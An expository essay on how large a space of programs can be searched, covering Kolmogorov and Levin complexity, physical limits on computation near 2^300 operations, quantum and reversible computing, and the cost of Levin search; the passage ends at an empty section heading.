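# How large a space of programs can be searched for capable algorithms?

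## What does it mean to search a space of programs, and how is its size measured?

A program search is any process that generates candidate programs, tests them on some task and keeps the ones that do well. The crudest version tests every possible program in order of length. Biological evolution is also a program search, if a genome counts as a program for building an organism. So is machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. Much of the mathematics these searches share comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. Its basic idea is to measure an object's complexity by the length of the programs that produce it.

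Physics limits how far a search can get. Every test of a candidate program takes operations, and physical estimates put the maximum number that any search could ever perform near $2^{300}$. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the search space, a term used for several quite different quantities.

### Programs as bit strings

Program space is the set of all programs in one fixed language, usually sorted by length. A computer stores a program as a string of 0s and 1s. Each position can take two values, so there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$. There are eight strings of three bits, about a million of 20 bits, and about $10^{30}$ of 100 bits. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, counts fewer than $2^n$ strings shorter than $n$ bits, so the strings of exactly $n$ bits outnumber all the shorter ones combined.

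Program length is conventionally measured in bits so that programs written in different alphabets can be compared fairly. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) explains that a larger alphabet makes every program look shorter, so the length in symbols must be multiplied by the logarithm of the number of symbols. A keyboard with 95 printable characters gives about 6.6 bits per character, so a line of 46 characters can hold roughly 300 bits.

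Blind search learns nothing from a failed candidate except that it failed. Suppose exactly one string of $n$ bits solves the task. A blind searcher will try half of the $2^n$ strings on average, and all of them in the worst case, so each added bit doubles the work. At a billion tests per second, 60 bits take up to 37 years, 61 bits take up to 73, and 100 bits take up to 40 trillion. The search will eventually succeed if the searcher can recognise a right answer. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the example of proving a theorem by listing all possible proofs until one checks out. This requires no knowledge of mathematics, only time exponential in the length of the proof.

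### Three ways to measure a program

The description length of a program or object is the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed code. It depends on the code, and a wasteful code gives a large number. Kolmogorov complexity removes the waste by taking the shortest program that outputs the object. For a string $x$ and a reference language $U$,

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Some short programs do a surprising amount: in remarks on a contest entry, IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), the computer scientist John Tromp lists a program of 167 bits that prints, for each whole number in turn, whether it is prime, and goes on for as long as the machine has memory.

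Such cases are rare, by a counting argument. Grünwald and Vitányi show in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most a fraction $2^{m-n}$ of the strings of $n$ bits have complexity $m$ or less. For example, at most one in $2^{300}$ strings of 1,000 bits has a description of 700 bits or fewer.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Shalizi's notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives a short proof. If some program could compute it, we could use that program to build another, V, that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than the length of V. But because V prints that string, the string's complexity is at most the length of V, a contradiction. Any working program sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, but no algorithm can establish lower bounds above some fixed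 limit, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen also note in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025).

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a searcher cannot. Levin complexity, after Leonid Levin, charges for both:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{|p| + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the score. A 100-bit program that runs for $2^{40}$ steps scores 140, which is worse than the 130 scored by a 120-bit program that finishes in $2^{10}$ steps. A speed prior is a weighting of programs that penalises time at this rate, along with length. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains that the two terms are added because their sum is the logarithm of the time that Levin search, a method for running all programs in parallel, needs to find the object.

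### How much the choice of language matters

All these lengths depend on the language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For a suitable reference language $U$ and any other language $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The inequality holds because an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, can be put in front of the shortest program for $x$ in $V$. The result is a program for $x$ in $U$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. If $V$ is also a suitable reference language, the inequality holds in the other direction too, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant.

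Textbooks tend to say little more about the constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), which uses LISP and Python as its two languages, allows that the constant may be large but calls it irrelevant for long enough strings. Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that complexities measured in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. That seems right for a novel, which takes millions of bits.

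It is much less comforting for an algorithm of a few hundred bits, where the constant can be as large as the length being measured. Tromp's binary lambda calculus is among the tersest programming languages, and an interpreter for it, written in itself, takes 232 bits. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a toy language with eight commands, takes 112 bytes (896 bits) in the same language. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues suggest constants between $10^4$ and $10^5$ bits. *LT^2C^2* (2013), on the complexity of short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for such sequences and points out that for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal. Likewise, one can always design a language in which the desired program is a single instruction.

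Levin wrote in 1977 that when complexity appears in an exponent, a constant has to be in the tens of bits to be acceptable in practice. Program search is such a case, because the work of blind search is 2 to the power of the program's length. A discrepancy of 232 bits changes that work by a factor of about $10^{70}$.

The constant is an upper limit, and an algorithm may well translate from one language to another without an interpreter and with few extra bits. But "this algorithm takes 300 bits" means very little without naming the language, which should be one that nobody built around the answer. Python programs look short partly because the count leaves out the interpreter and its libraries, which contain many millions of bits that someone also had to find.

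### Nominal size, search budget and effective search space

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked his readers to imagine all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ such specifications, a number with some 300 billion decimal digits. He was warning against generalising about minds, because a claim that every mind in this space has some property has that many chances to be false. The nominal size of the space, meaning the number of programs in it, is the right quantity for that argument. It is a poor guide to how hard it would be to find a mind of a given kind, because it doesn't account for how many specifications would produce one or how the search is done.

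The search budget is the total number of elementary operations available to the searcher, usually written as a power of two. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second for a year has a budget of about $2^{85}$ operations. If testing one candidate takes a million operations, that is enough for about $2^{65}$ tests.

The budget has to cover the effective search space, which is the expected number of candidates a method must try before it succeeds. This number depends on the proposal distribution, the probabilities with which the method generates candidates. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected number of tries is $1/p$, whatever the program's length.

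If programs are 1,000 bits long, only one string works, and the searcher draws strings uniformly at random, then $p$ is $2^{-1000}$ and the search is hopeless. If most of the bits make no difference to the result, so that $2^{980}$ of the strings work, then $p$ rises to $2^{-20}$ and about a million tries are enough. If only one string works but the searcher has a generator that gets each bit right 99 times in 100, the chance of getting all 1,000 right is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The nominal space is the same size in all three cases. Such a good generator is hard to obtain, but evolution and machine learning each build up something like it during the search. For these methods $p$ changes as the search proceeds, so $1/p$ no longer directly gives the expected number of tries, but that number is still the relevant measure.

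Search time also depends on how long programs take to run. Ray Solomonoff estimated it as $T/P$, where $T$ is the time the solution takes to run and $P$ is the probability that the search method assigns to it. He called this ratio "conceptual jump size", according to Grace Solomonoff in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. If a searcher knows only that shorter programs come first, $P$ is about $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits, so each extra bit again doubles the estimate for a given $T$. Schmidhuber (2002), in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, uses the ratio to divide up time, giving each program no more than its probability times the total search time. He then shifts the probabilities by reusing code that solved earlier tasks. In Achille and Soatto's terms, experience lets a solver write good programs in fewer bits, and each bit saved can halve the search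 time.

### Bits of selection

A search can also be measured by how unusual its result is. The number of bits of selection is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of candidates that do at least as well as the one chosen. This measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which calls it "optimization power". Choosing the second best of eight options gives two bits, because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good.

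If a searcher draws a million programs at random, tests them all and keeps the best, about one program in a million in the whole space will be as good or better. Since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is 19.9, the winner carries about 20 bits of selection. Two million draws would give 21. A blind searcher needs about $2^b$ tries to get $b$ bits, so the last bit takes as many tries as all the earlier ones together.

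That exchange rate holds only for blind search. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials, which is a fair objection if one wants to know how much work a result took. Suppose a machine starts only when all 20 of its switches are in the right position, a setting that carries 20 bits however it is found. Someone who can see only whether the machine starts has about a million combinations to try. If each switch has a lamp that lights when that switch is right, they need at most 20 flips.

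The fraction also depends on a reference class. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the fraction as the probability of doing as well without optimisation, under a default distribution. One commenter on the paper argues that finding the right default is the whole problem. For programs, the usual default is uniform over the strings of a fixed language, so the fraction again depends on the choice of language.

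### Solomonoff induction, evolution and gradient descent

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of data will continue by using every program whose output begins with that data. It gives each program a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, so each extra bit halves a program's influence on the prediction. Nobody can carry out this procedure exactly, and *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* estimates that following it for even a simple question would not finish before the heat death of the universe.

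Evolution generates new genomes by copying existing ones with mutations and, in sexual species, by recombining them. Each genome is tested by whether its bearer leaves offspring. Evolution's proposal distribution therefore stays close to genomes that have already worked.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, treats the network's parameters as the program. It calculates how to change all of them at once, by small amounts, to reduce the error on the training data, then makes those changes and repeats the calculation. An unsuccessful candidate therefore provides a direction for the next step, whereas in a blind search it would show only that the candidate failed.

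## Where does a limit near 2^300 come from?

A search budget can be no larger than the number of operations that physics allows. Several people have estimated that number, starting from the mass of the Earth, the age of the universe or the energy in matter, and many of the results fall near $2^{300}$. These estimates don't all count the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They are also rough, but a factor of ten is only 3.3 bits, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million moves the limit by only about 20 bits.

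### A computer the size of the Earth

The oldest estimate starts from a limit on speed. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits per second per gram of its mass. Hans-Joachim Bremermann was a mathematician and biophysicist at Berkeley, and his argument needs only two facts of physics. A machine of mass $m$ contains at most $mc^2$ of energy to share out among the states that represent its bits. And by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Bremermann read it, anyone who measures an energy within a time $\Delta t$ is left with an uncertainty of at least $h/\Delta t$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. Each bit therefore needs at least that much energy to be legible, and the machine can handle at most $mc^2\Delta t/h$ bits in the time $\Delta t$. Per kilogram and per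 second, that is

$$\frac{c^2}{h} \approx 1.36 \times 10^{50} \text{ bits}.$$

Bremermann rounded this up to $2 \times 10^{50}$. He then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, which he put at up to ten billion years:

$$2 \times 10^{50} \times 6 \times 10^{24}\text{ kg} \times 3 \times 10^{17}\text{ s} \approx 4 \times 10^{92} \text{ bits}.$$

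He gave the result as about $10^{93}$, which is $2^{309}$, and later writers have repeated that figure. With the unrounded rate and the modern estimate of the Earth's age, 4.5 billion years, the product is $1.2 \times 10^{92}$, or $2^{306}$.

A problem that requires processing more than $10^{93}$ bits is called transcomputational. Such problems are easy to find. Examples include checking a circuit with 309 on-off inputs by trying every combination, and comparing all the black-and-white patterns on an 18-by-18 grid.

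Bremermann's own example had 300 variables, each either 0 or 1, which gives $2^{300}$ or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. He wrote that nobody could search them all even if each case took only one bit of processing. This is not quite right, because his own figures allow $4 \times 10^{92}$ bits, enough to cover the cases nearly 200 times. But his conclusion holds if every variable must be read in every case, since that takes 300 bits per case, or about $6 \times 10^{92}$ bits in total.

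This passage is the best source for the number 300, but it concerns optimisation in general, not programs. *If it’s not fast enough, it doesn’t matter how good it is*, a forum comment, applies the number to programs, claiming that a brute-force generator won't be fast enough to produce any algorithm of 300 bits, but it offers no calculation. Whether the figure is right therefore depends on the physical estimates.

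Physicists have since found fault with Bremermann's derivation but arrived at a similar number. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd notes that Bremermann misread the uncertainty principle, which does not limit how quickly one can measure an energy. Lloyd instead used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. By this theorem, a system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change into a distinguishable state, where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. The system can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second. For one kilogram this comes to $5.4 \times 10^{50}$, exactly four times $c^2/h$, so the correction adds two bits. Spreading the same energy over $N$ logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate runs $N$ times slower.

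### The observable universe

Lloyd went on to apply the theorem to everything in view. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, takes a density of $10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre and an age $t$ of about $10^{10}$ years, and treats the universe as a region of volume $c^3t^3$. Multiplying density by volume gives the mass, multiplying by $c^2$ gives the energy, dividing by $\hbar$ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by $t$ gives the total:

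$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{\rho\, c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx \frac{10^{-27} \times 2.4 \times 10^{42} \times 10^{70}}{10^{-34}} \approx 2 \times 10^{119}.$$

Lloyd ignores factors of less than about ten and reports $10^{120}$, which is $2^{399}$.

The same paper also gives a number much closer to $2^{300}$. The amount of information a system can hold depends on its entropy, which is greatest if all the matter turns into radiation. Lloyd finds that the number of bits is then roughly the number of operations to the power 3/4, or $10^{90}$, which is about $2^{299}$. If gravity can store information too, the figure rises to $10^{120}$ bits, though Lloyd cautions that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity.

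The number of operations limits a search, and on Lloyd's figures that limit is near $2^{400}$. The figure of $10^{90}$ measures memory, which a search can reuse by testing one program at a time instead of storing all its candidates at once.

Lloyd expects the computing power available to humanity to remain far below that total, however. Most of the energy is in the mass of protons and neutrons, and the "operations" are mostly particles moving and colliding.

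### Paying for each erased bit

A different estimate starts from the energy a computer uses. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ gives off at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the information in an erased bit must move either to another part of the computer's memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

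Ordinary computers constantly erase bits. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns one, and the inputs usually cannot be recovered from the output. The number of operations such a machine can perform is roughly the available energy divided by $kT \ln 2$.

The background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 kelvin. Cooling a computer below that takes more energy than it saves, at least for now. At 3 kelvin the cost per bit is

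$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 3 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-23} \text{ joules}.$$

The Sun radiates $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules per second, and the ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of roughly $10^{53}$ kilograms. Dividing different stocks of energy by the energy required per bit gives the following numbers of bits.

| Energy source | Joules | Erasures at 3 K | Power of two |
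|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output for a year | $1.2 \times 10^{34}$ | $4 \times 10^{56}$ | $2^{188}$ |
| The Sun's output for ten billion years | $1.2 \times 10^{44}$ | $4 \times 10^{66}$ | $2^{221}$ |
| A hundred billion such stars for ten billion years | $1.2 \times 10^{55}$ | $4 \times 10^{77}$ | $2^{258}$ |
| All the energy one observer can ever collect | $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{90}$ | $2^{299}$ |
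| All ordinary matter in the observable universe, converted to energy | $9 \times 10^{69}$ | $3 \times 10^{92}$ | $2^{307}$ |

The fourth row uses a result from Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation*. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter is moving permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads out at nearly the speed of light, uses tiny black holes to turn whatever it meets into radiation, and beams the radiation home. Machines that go more than half the distance to the horizon can never get a signal back, so only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon can supply energy. The radiation from that volume loses on average seven-eighths of its energy on the way, since expansion stretches its waves. The energy collected is therefore 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon, or about twice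 that once their formula allows for the matter that slows the expansion.

This route to $2^{300}$ is the most clearly relevant to search. It gives the amount of computation a civilisation could do with irreversible computers at today's background temperature if it used all the energy it could ever gather.

The near-match with Bremermann's figure is a coincidence. His Earth-sized computer has a mass-energy of $5 \times 10^{41}$ joules, enough for only about $2^{213}$ erasures at 3 kelvin. If it ran at his maximum rate and erased one bit for each bit it processed, it would use up its whole mass in about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ seconds. To run at that rate for billions of years, it would have to give off almost no heat.

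### Reversible computing

In principle, a computer can work without giving off heat. Lloyd explains that John von Neumann was wrong when he guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate $kT \ln 2$ of energy. Landauer's argument covers only operations that lose information. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses nothing, since the same operation undoes it, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation.

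Exhaustive search suits a reversible computer. The machine steps from one candidate to the next by adding 1 to a number, which it can undo. It runs the test, records a single bit if the candidate passes, and then runs the test backwards to restore its memory. It needs to erase almost nothing, but it takes roughly twice as many steps, plus some extra time or memory to make the test reversible.

With perfect hardware of this kind, energy would limit only the speed of the search. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, the $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules of Krauss and Starkman's harvest would support about $2 \times 10^{101}$ operations per second, or $2^{395}$ over ten billion years. Even this limit may not be final, since the physicist Stephen Jordan described a scheme in 2017 in which a quantum computer needs arbitrarily little energy per step.

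Nobody has built anything close to this. *Back to the Future* (2018), which argues for reversible computing, says the idea of using it to save energy in all computing "languished in the academic backwaters" for decades. Real machines also make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it. But these are engineering difficulties rather than laws of physics. A search that erases one bit for every thousand operations gains 10 bits over the figures in the table, and one that erases one bit for every million gains 20.

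### Temperature and the far future

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature. A computer at room temperature therefore gets about a hundredth as many erasures per joule as one at 3 kelvin, which shrinks the searchable space by nearly seven bits. Computing later could gain many more bits than that, because the background radiation cools as the universe expands.

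The background radiation will not cool to absolute zero, because in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, the horizon gives off faint radiation at about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. Krauss and Starkman use this as the lowest practical temperature and get a limit of $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits, or $2^{399}$. The energy is the same as in the table, so the extra factor of about $2^{100}$ comes entirely from waiting for the background to cool, which would take about a trillion years at the current rate of expansion.

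The closeness of this figure to Lloyd's $10^{120}$ is striking, considering that one describes the future of a single observer and the other the past of everything in view. But it says nothing about how likely either is to be useful. (Krauss and Starkman also translate their limit into calendar time: Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot last more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings of 18 months each.)

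Energy may not be the right resource to count. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that a computer can erase information using other conserved quantities instead, such as angular momentum from an ordered store of spinning particles. Making such a store presumably takes work, unless someone finds one ready-made.

These calculations all assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as it does now. The limits would be much tighter if the acceleration increased, and more matter would come within reach if it stopped. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any civilisation's total energy is finite however the universe expands. The only exception they allow is computing with almost no dissipation, which could make infinitely many computations possible on finite energy, under certain assumptions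 about how fast the computer can shed heat.

### Grover's algorithm

The estimates so far also assume that searching $N$ candidates takes $N$ tests, but Lov Grover found in 1996 that a quantum computer can do it in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. It starts with an equal mixture of all the candidates and repeatedly applies an operation that slightly raises the probability of measuring the right one. After about $0.8\sqrt{N}$ repetitions, a measurement almost certainly finds it. Since the square root of $2^{600}$ is $2^{300}$, this seems to double the length of the programs within reach.

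With Grover's algorithm, searching all 500-bit keys would need only about $2^{250}$ steps, so the number of operations available in the universe does not rule it out. Omohundro (2014) overlooks this in *The Whole Universe Can’t Search 500 Bits*. He estimates that the universe can perform $10^{122}$ operations, or about $2^{405}$, which is slightly higher than the figure in Lloyd's paper, and concludes that it could not try every 500-bit key even as "a massive quantum computer".

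The full doubling is out of reach for another reason, which is that the steps have to come one after another. Suppose $k$ quantum computers share the work and each has time for $s$ steps. Each can cover about $s^2$ candidates, so together they cover $ks^2$. The total budget is $B = ks$ steps, and so the number of candidates is

$$N \approx B \times s.$$

The reach of a budget of $2^{300}$ steps depends on how many steps each machine performs in sequence. It would be 300 bits if each machine performed only one step, and 600 bits if a single machine performed them all. At a billion steps per second, a machine performs about $2^{88}$ steps in ten billion years, which raises the reach from 300 to 388 bits.

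Faster machines extend the reach, but physics limits their speed. Bremermann reports that his colleague W. W. Bledsoe calculated that a computer made of ordinary dense matter needs at least about $10^{-20}$ seconds to fetch information from its memory, because the signal has to cross the machine. At one step per $10^{-20}$ seconds, $s = 2^{125}$ and the reach is 425 bits. Even one step per Planck time, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds and the scale at which known physics breaks down, allows only $2^{202}$ steps and a reach of 502 bits.

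*Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, the thesis of computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a related constraint. In a crude model, a classical searcher can look through only about $10^{61}$ stored bits before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of reach, although up to $10^{122}$ bits may be accessible in principle. A quantum searcher could come closer to searching them all. Program search is less restricted by this limit than database search because it can generate candidates as it runs.

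Quantum steps are reversible, so we can combine Grover's algorithm with the earlier $2^{395}$ operations for perfect reversible hardware. At Bledsoe's speed, the result is 520 bits.

### Subtracting the cost of a test

So far we have assumed that testing a candidate takes one operation, which is unrealistically few. If each test takes $2^t$ operations, $2^{300}$ classical operations are enough to test $2^{300-t}$ candidates.

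For a test that takes little computation, such as running a short program for a million operations and comparing its output with the right answer, $t$ is 20. The search can then cover all programs of about 280 bits. A thousand times more computation per test would reduce this to 270.

Testing whether a program can do what a person does over a lifetime is much dearer. A rough price comes from the comments on Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, a blog post about whether anyone could find a superintelligent program by search. One commenter puts the brain at $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt tentatively suggests 100 updates a second. If each update of a synapse takes a thousand elementary operations, then 80 years cost

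$$10^{14} \times 100 \times 1{,}000 \times 2.5 \times 10^{9}\text{ s} = 2.5 \times 10^{28} \approx 2^{94} \text{ operations}.$$

That leaves $2^{206}$ candidates from a budget of $2^{300}$, or $2^{127}$ if the budget is the Sun's lifetime energy output at one erasure per operation. Husfeldt doubted that such figures for the brain mean much, and the calculation leaves out the world the simulated person would live in. But a thousandfold error would change the exponent by only about 10.

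The correction assumes that every candidate gets the whole test. Most random programs fail immediately, and a searcher can drop them after a few steps, so the average test may take far less computation than a full lifetime. In that case the true figure lies between 206 and 300 bits, depending on how many programs look promising for a long time before they fail.

### Today's computers and cryptographic keys

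Present-day computing is far below these limits. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the world's computers performed about $10^{31}$, or $2^{103}$, elementary operations in the two years to 2001. By 2025 the largest AI training runs had passed $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, or $2^{86}$. Each floating-point operation takes perhaps a thousand elementary ones, which makes the total about $2^{96}$ elementary operations. Training runs keep growing, but a tenfold increase raises the exponent by only about three.

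Better chips would not close the gap. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts Landauer's limit at about $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per joule at room temperature. A data centre that draws one gigawatt for a year uses $3 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so irreversible chips operating at this limit could perform about $10^{37}$ erasures, or $2^{123}$. Forethought cites an estimate that current chip technology has room for only another 200-fold improvement in efficiency, or about $2^8$.

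Cryptographers use the same reasoning to choose the length of keys, the secret numbers that unlock encrypted messages. A common length is 128 bits, and our ideal data centre could not even count through all the 128-bit keys in a year. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer would try them all in less than $10^{-36}$ seconds, and all the 256-bit keys in about two minutes. But a 256-bit key is safe from an irreversible computer running on the Sun's entire lifetime output, because that energy is too little by a factor of $2^{35}$ to count through all the keys. A 256-bit key also guards against Grover's algorithm, which would need about $2^{128}$ steps to find it.

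Counting arguments of this sort apply best to cryptographic keys. Only one key is right, and designers work hard to ensure that an attacker learns nothing from a nearly right one. The attacker therefore has little choice but to try them all.

### How realistic and how hard is the limit?

A limit of $2^{300}$ operations is a safe upper bound for irreversible computers, the kind people now build, but it is far too high to be a realistic forecast. Performing that many operations would mean sending machines across billions of light years, turning everything they found into energy and using all of it on one search. A civilisation that stayed around its own star would have about $2^{221}$ operations, and would need some of them for testing.

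Reversible hardware, a colder universe or quantum search would each break the limit near 2^300, so it is not a hard limit like the speed of light. The most generous combination above reached 520 bits. We can say with more confidence that nobody will ever try all strings of 600 bits unless near-perfect reversible computing can run almost indefinitely or quantum computers escape the known limits on speed. Whether the limit is 200 or 500 bits hardly matters to an argument about programs that are millions of bits long.

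Whether the search is blind does matter. In *Transcomputational Problems*, Lipton and Regan (2015) say that Bremermann's limit "is not a limit", mainly because a better algorithm can avoid the brute-force work. Their example is testing whether a number is prime. For a 600-bit number, trying every possible divisor up to its square root would take about $2^{300}$ divisions, but a laptop using a modern method needs about a second. Accepting an approximate answer or using special structure in the problem can save as much work.

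Husfeldt and the mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed about how far this helps with programs. Husfeldt argued that a superintelligent program surely exists among all possible programs but that exhaustive search will never find it, and that for many problems nobody knows a better method. He granted that evolution had followed some path of gradual improvements to the human brain, but doubted that we know how to find such a path. Häggström agreed that exhaustive search would fail but thought Husfeldt's pessimism unwarranted. He replied that if the space of programs had no structure to exploit, we would not be able to write useful programs at all.

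## What would it cost to search programs blindly?

Dividing the available computation by the amount each test uses assumes that every test ends, but many programs never stop. Someone who tests programs one after another will get stuck on the first one with a loop whose exit condition is never met. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so the searcher can't filter out all the endless programs beforehand. A fixed time limit would end every test, but it might stop the program that solves the task just before it finishes.

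The solution is to let the programs take turns. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a textbook schedule in which program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, giving the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program eventually gets all the time it needs, whatever the others do, but program $k$ gets only one step in $2^k$. A 40-bit program may be about the trillionth in the list, and it would then be slowed by a factor of about 2 to the power of a trillion, too much for any computer to run it usefully.

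### Levin search

Levin search instead divides the time among programs according to their length. A program of $L$ bits gets a fraction $2^{-L}$ of the steps, so a 40-bit program runs about $2^{40}$ times slower than it would alone. Levin published the idea in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). *The Levin Translation* (2024), a blog post about the paper, points out that it also contains Levin's independent discovery of NP-completeness. A search problem is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge class of others.

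*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes the usual version, which works in phases. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every program of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-L}$ steps, where $L$ is the program's length. This limit includes the steps needed to check the output. If an output passes the check, the search ends. Otherwise, the searcher moves to phase $i+1$ and restarts all the programs with twice as many steps for each.

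In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. In phase 11, they run for 256 steps and two steps, and 11-bit programs run for the first time, for one step each. Each phase starts the programs again from the beginning, but the repeated work at most doubles the total because the time limits double with each phase.

To find the total cost, suppose that no program is the beginning of another, just as no telephone number is the beginning of another. For any such set of programs, the Kraft inequality guarantees that the fractions $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1. Phase $i$ therefore takes at most $2^i$ steps, and all phases up to and including $i$ take at most

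$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 2^i < 2^{i+1}.$$

Now let $p$ be a program of $L$ bits that solves the task and takes $t$ steps to run and check. It succeeds as soon as its allowance $2^{i-L}$ reaches $t$, which happens when $i = L + \log_2 t$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\text{total steps} < 2^{L + \log_2 t + 1} = 2 \cdot 2^{L} \cdot t.$$

If $t$ is not a power of two, rounding up to the next whole phase can add another factor of up to two. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, credits this proof to Solomonoff.

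The bound holds for every program that solves the task, so the one with the lowest Levin score, $L + \log_2 t$, gives the tightest bound. The search may finish well below it, because many programs crash or stop long before they reach their time limit.

### A 40-bit program and a 280-bit program

A 40-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, to run and check finishes in a millisecond on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Levin search finds it in phase 60 at the latest, after fewer than $2^{61}$, or $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, steps. That could take the same computer 73 years, but a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about two seconds.

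The search finds a 280-bit program with the same running time in phase 300. The bound is then $2^{301}$ steps, twice the budget of $2^{300}$ that physics seems to allow. The budget is certain to cover phase 299, which is enough to find any 279-bit program with this running time. It is also enough to find a 199-bit program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps, because the phase depends only on the sum of the program's length in bits and the exponent of its running time.

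This nearly matches the 280 bits that came from dividing the budget by a fixed $2^{20}$ operations per test. Levin search reaches programs one bit shorter, but it doesn't require knowing the running time in advance. Its bound still grows exponentially with program length. For a program of 1,000 bits, which is 125 bytes, the bound is $2^{1021}$ steps.

### A fast test of success

Levin search needs a quick way to recognise a right answer. Levin's page *Hardness of Search Problems* gives the examples of factoring, finding short proofs of theorems, and finding short, fast programs that generate a given string. These answers may be hard to find but are easy to check, in the case of factoring by multiplying the factors.

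A slow check raises $t$ for every candidate. Hutter shows how this can defeat Levin search with the example of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The school method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a faster one takes a number of steps proportional to $n^{2.81}$. If checking a product takes as long as computing it by the best known method, Levin search can never beat that method, even if it finds a faster program. The example is imperfect because a randomised test by Rūsiņš Freivalds checks a product in about $n^2$ steps with a small chance of error, but many other problems have no quick check of any kind.

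Chance makes checking dearer too. Hernández-Orallo adapts the method to tasks in which the same program can score differently from one trial to the next. The number of trials needed to confirm that a program is good enough is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2 \sigma^2}{m^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $m$ is the margin by which the program's average beats the pass mark, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, this comes to 384 trials, or between eight and nine extra bits. A search that tests very many programs also needs a stricter standard, because some bad ones will pass by luck. The usual correction for $2^{40}$ candidates raises the number of trials about fifteenfold, which is another four bits. Wrongly rejecting a good program matters less, since it gets another chance in the next phase.

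### What "optimal up to a constant factor" hides

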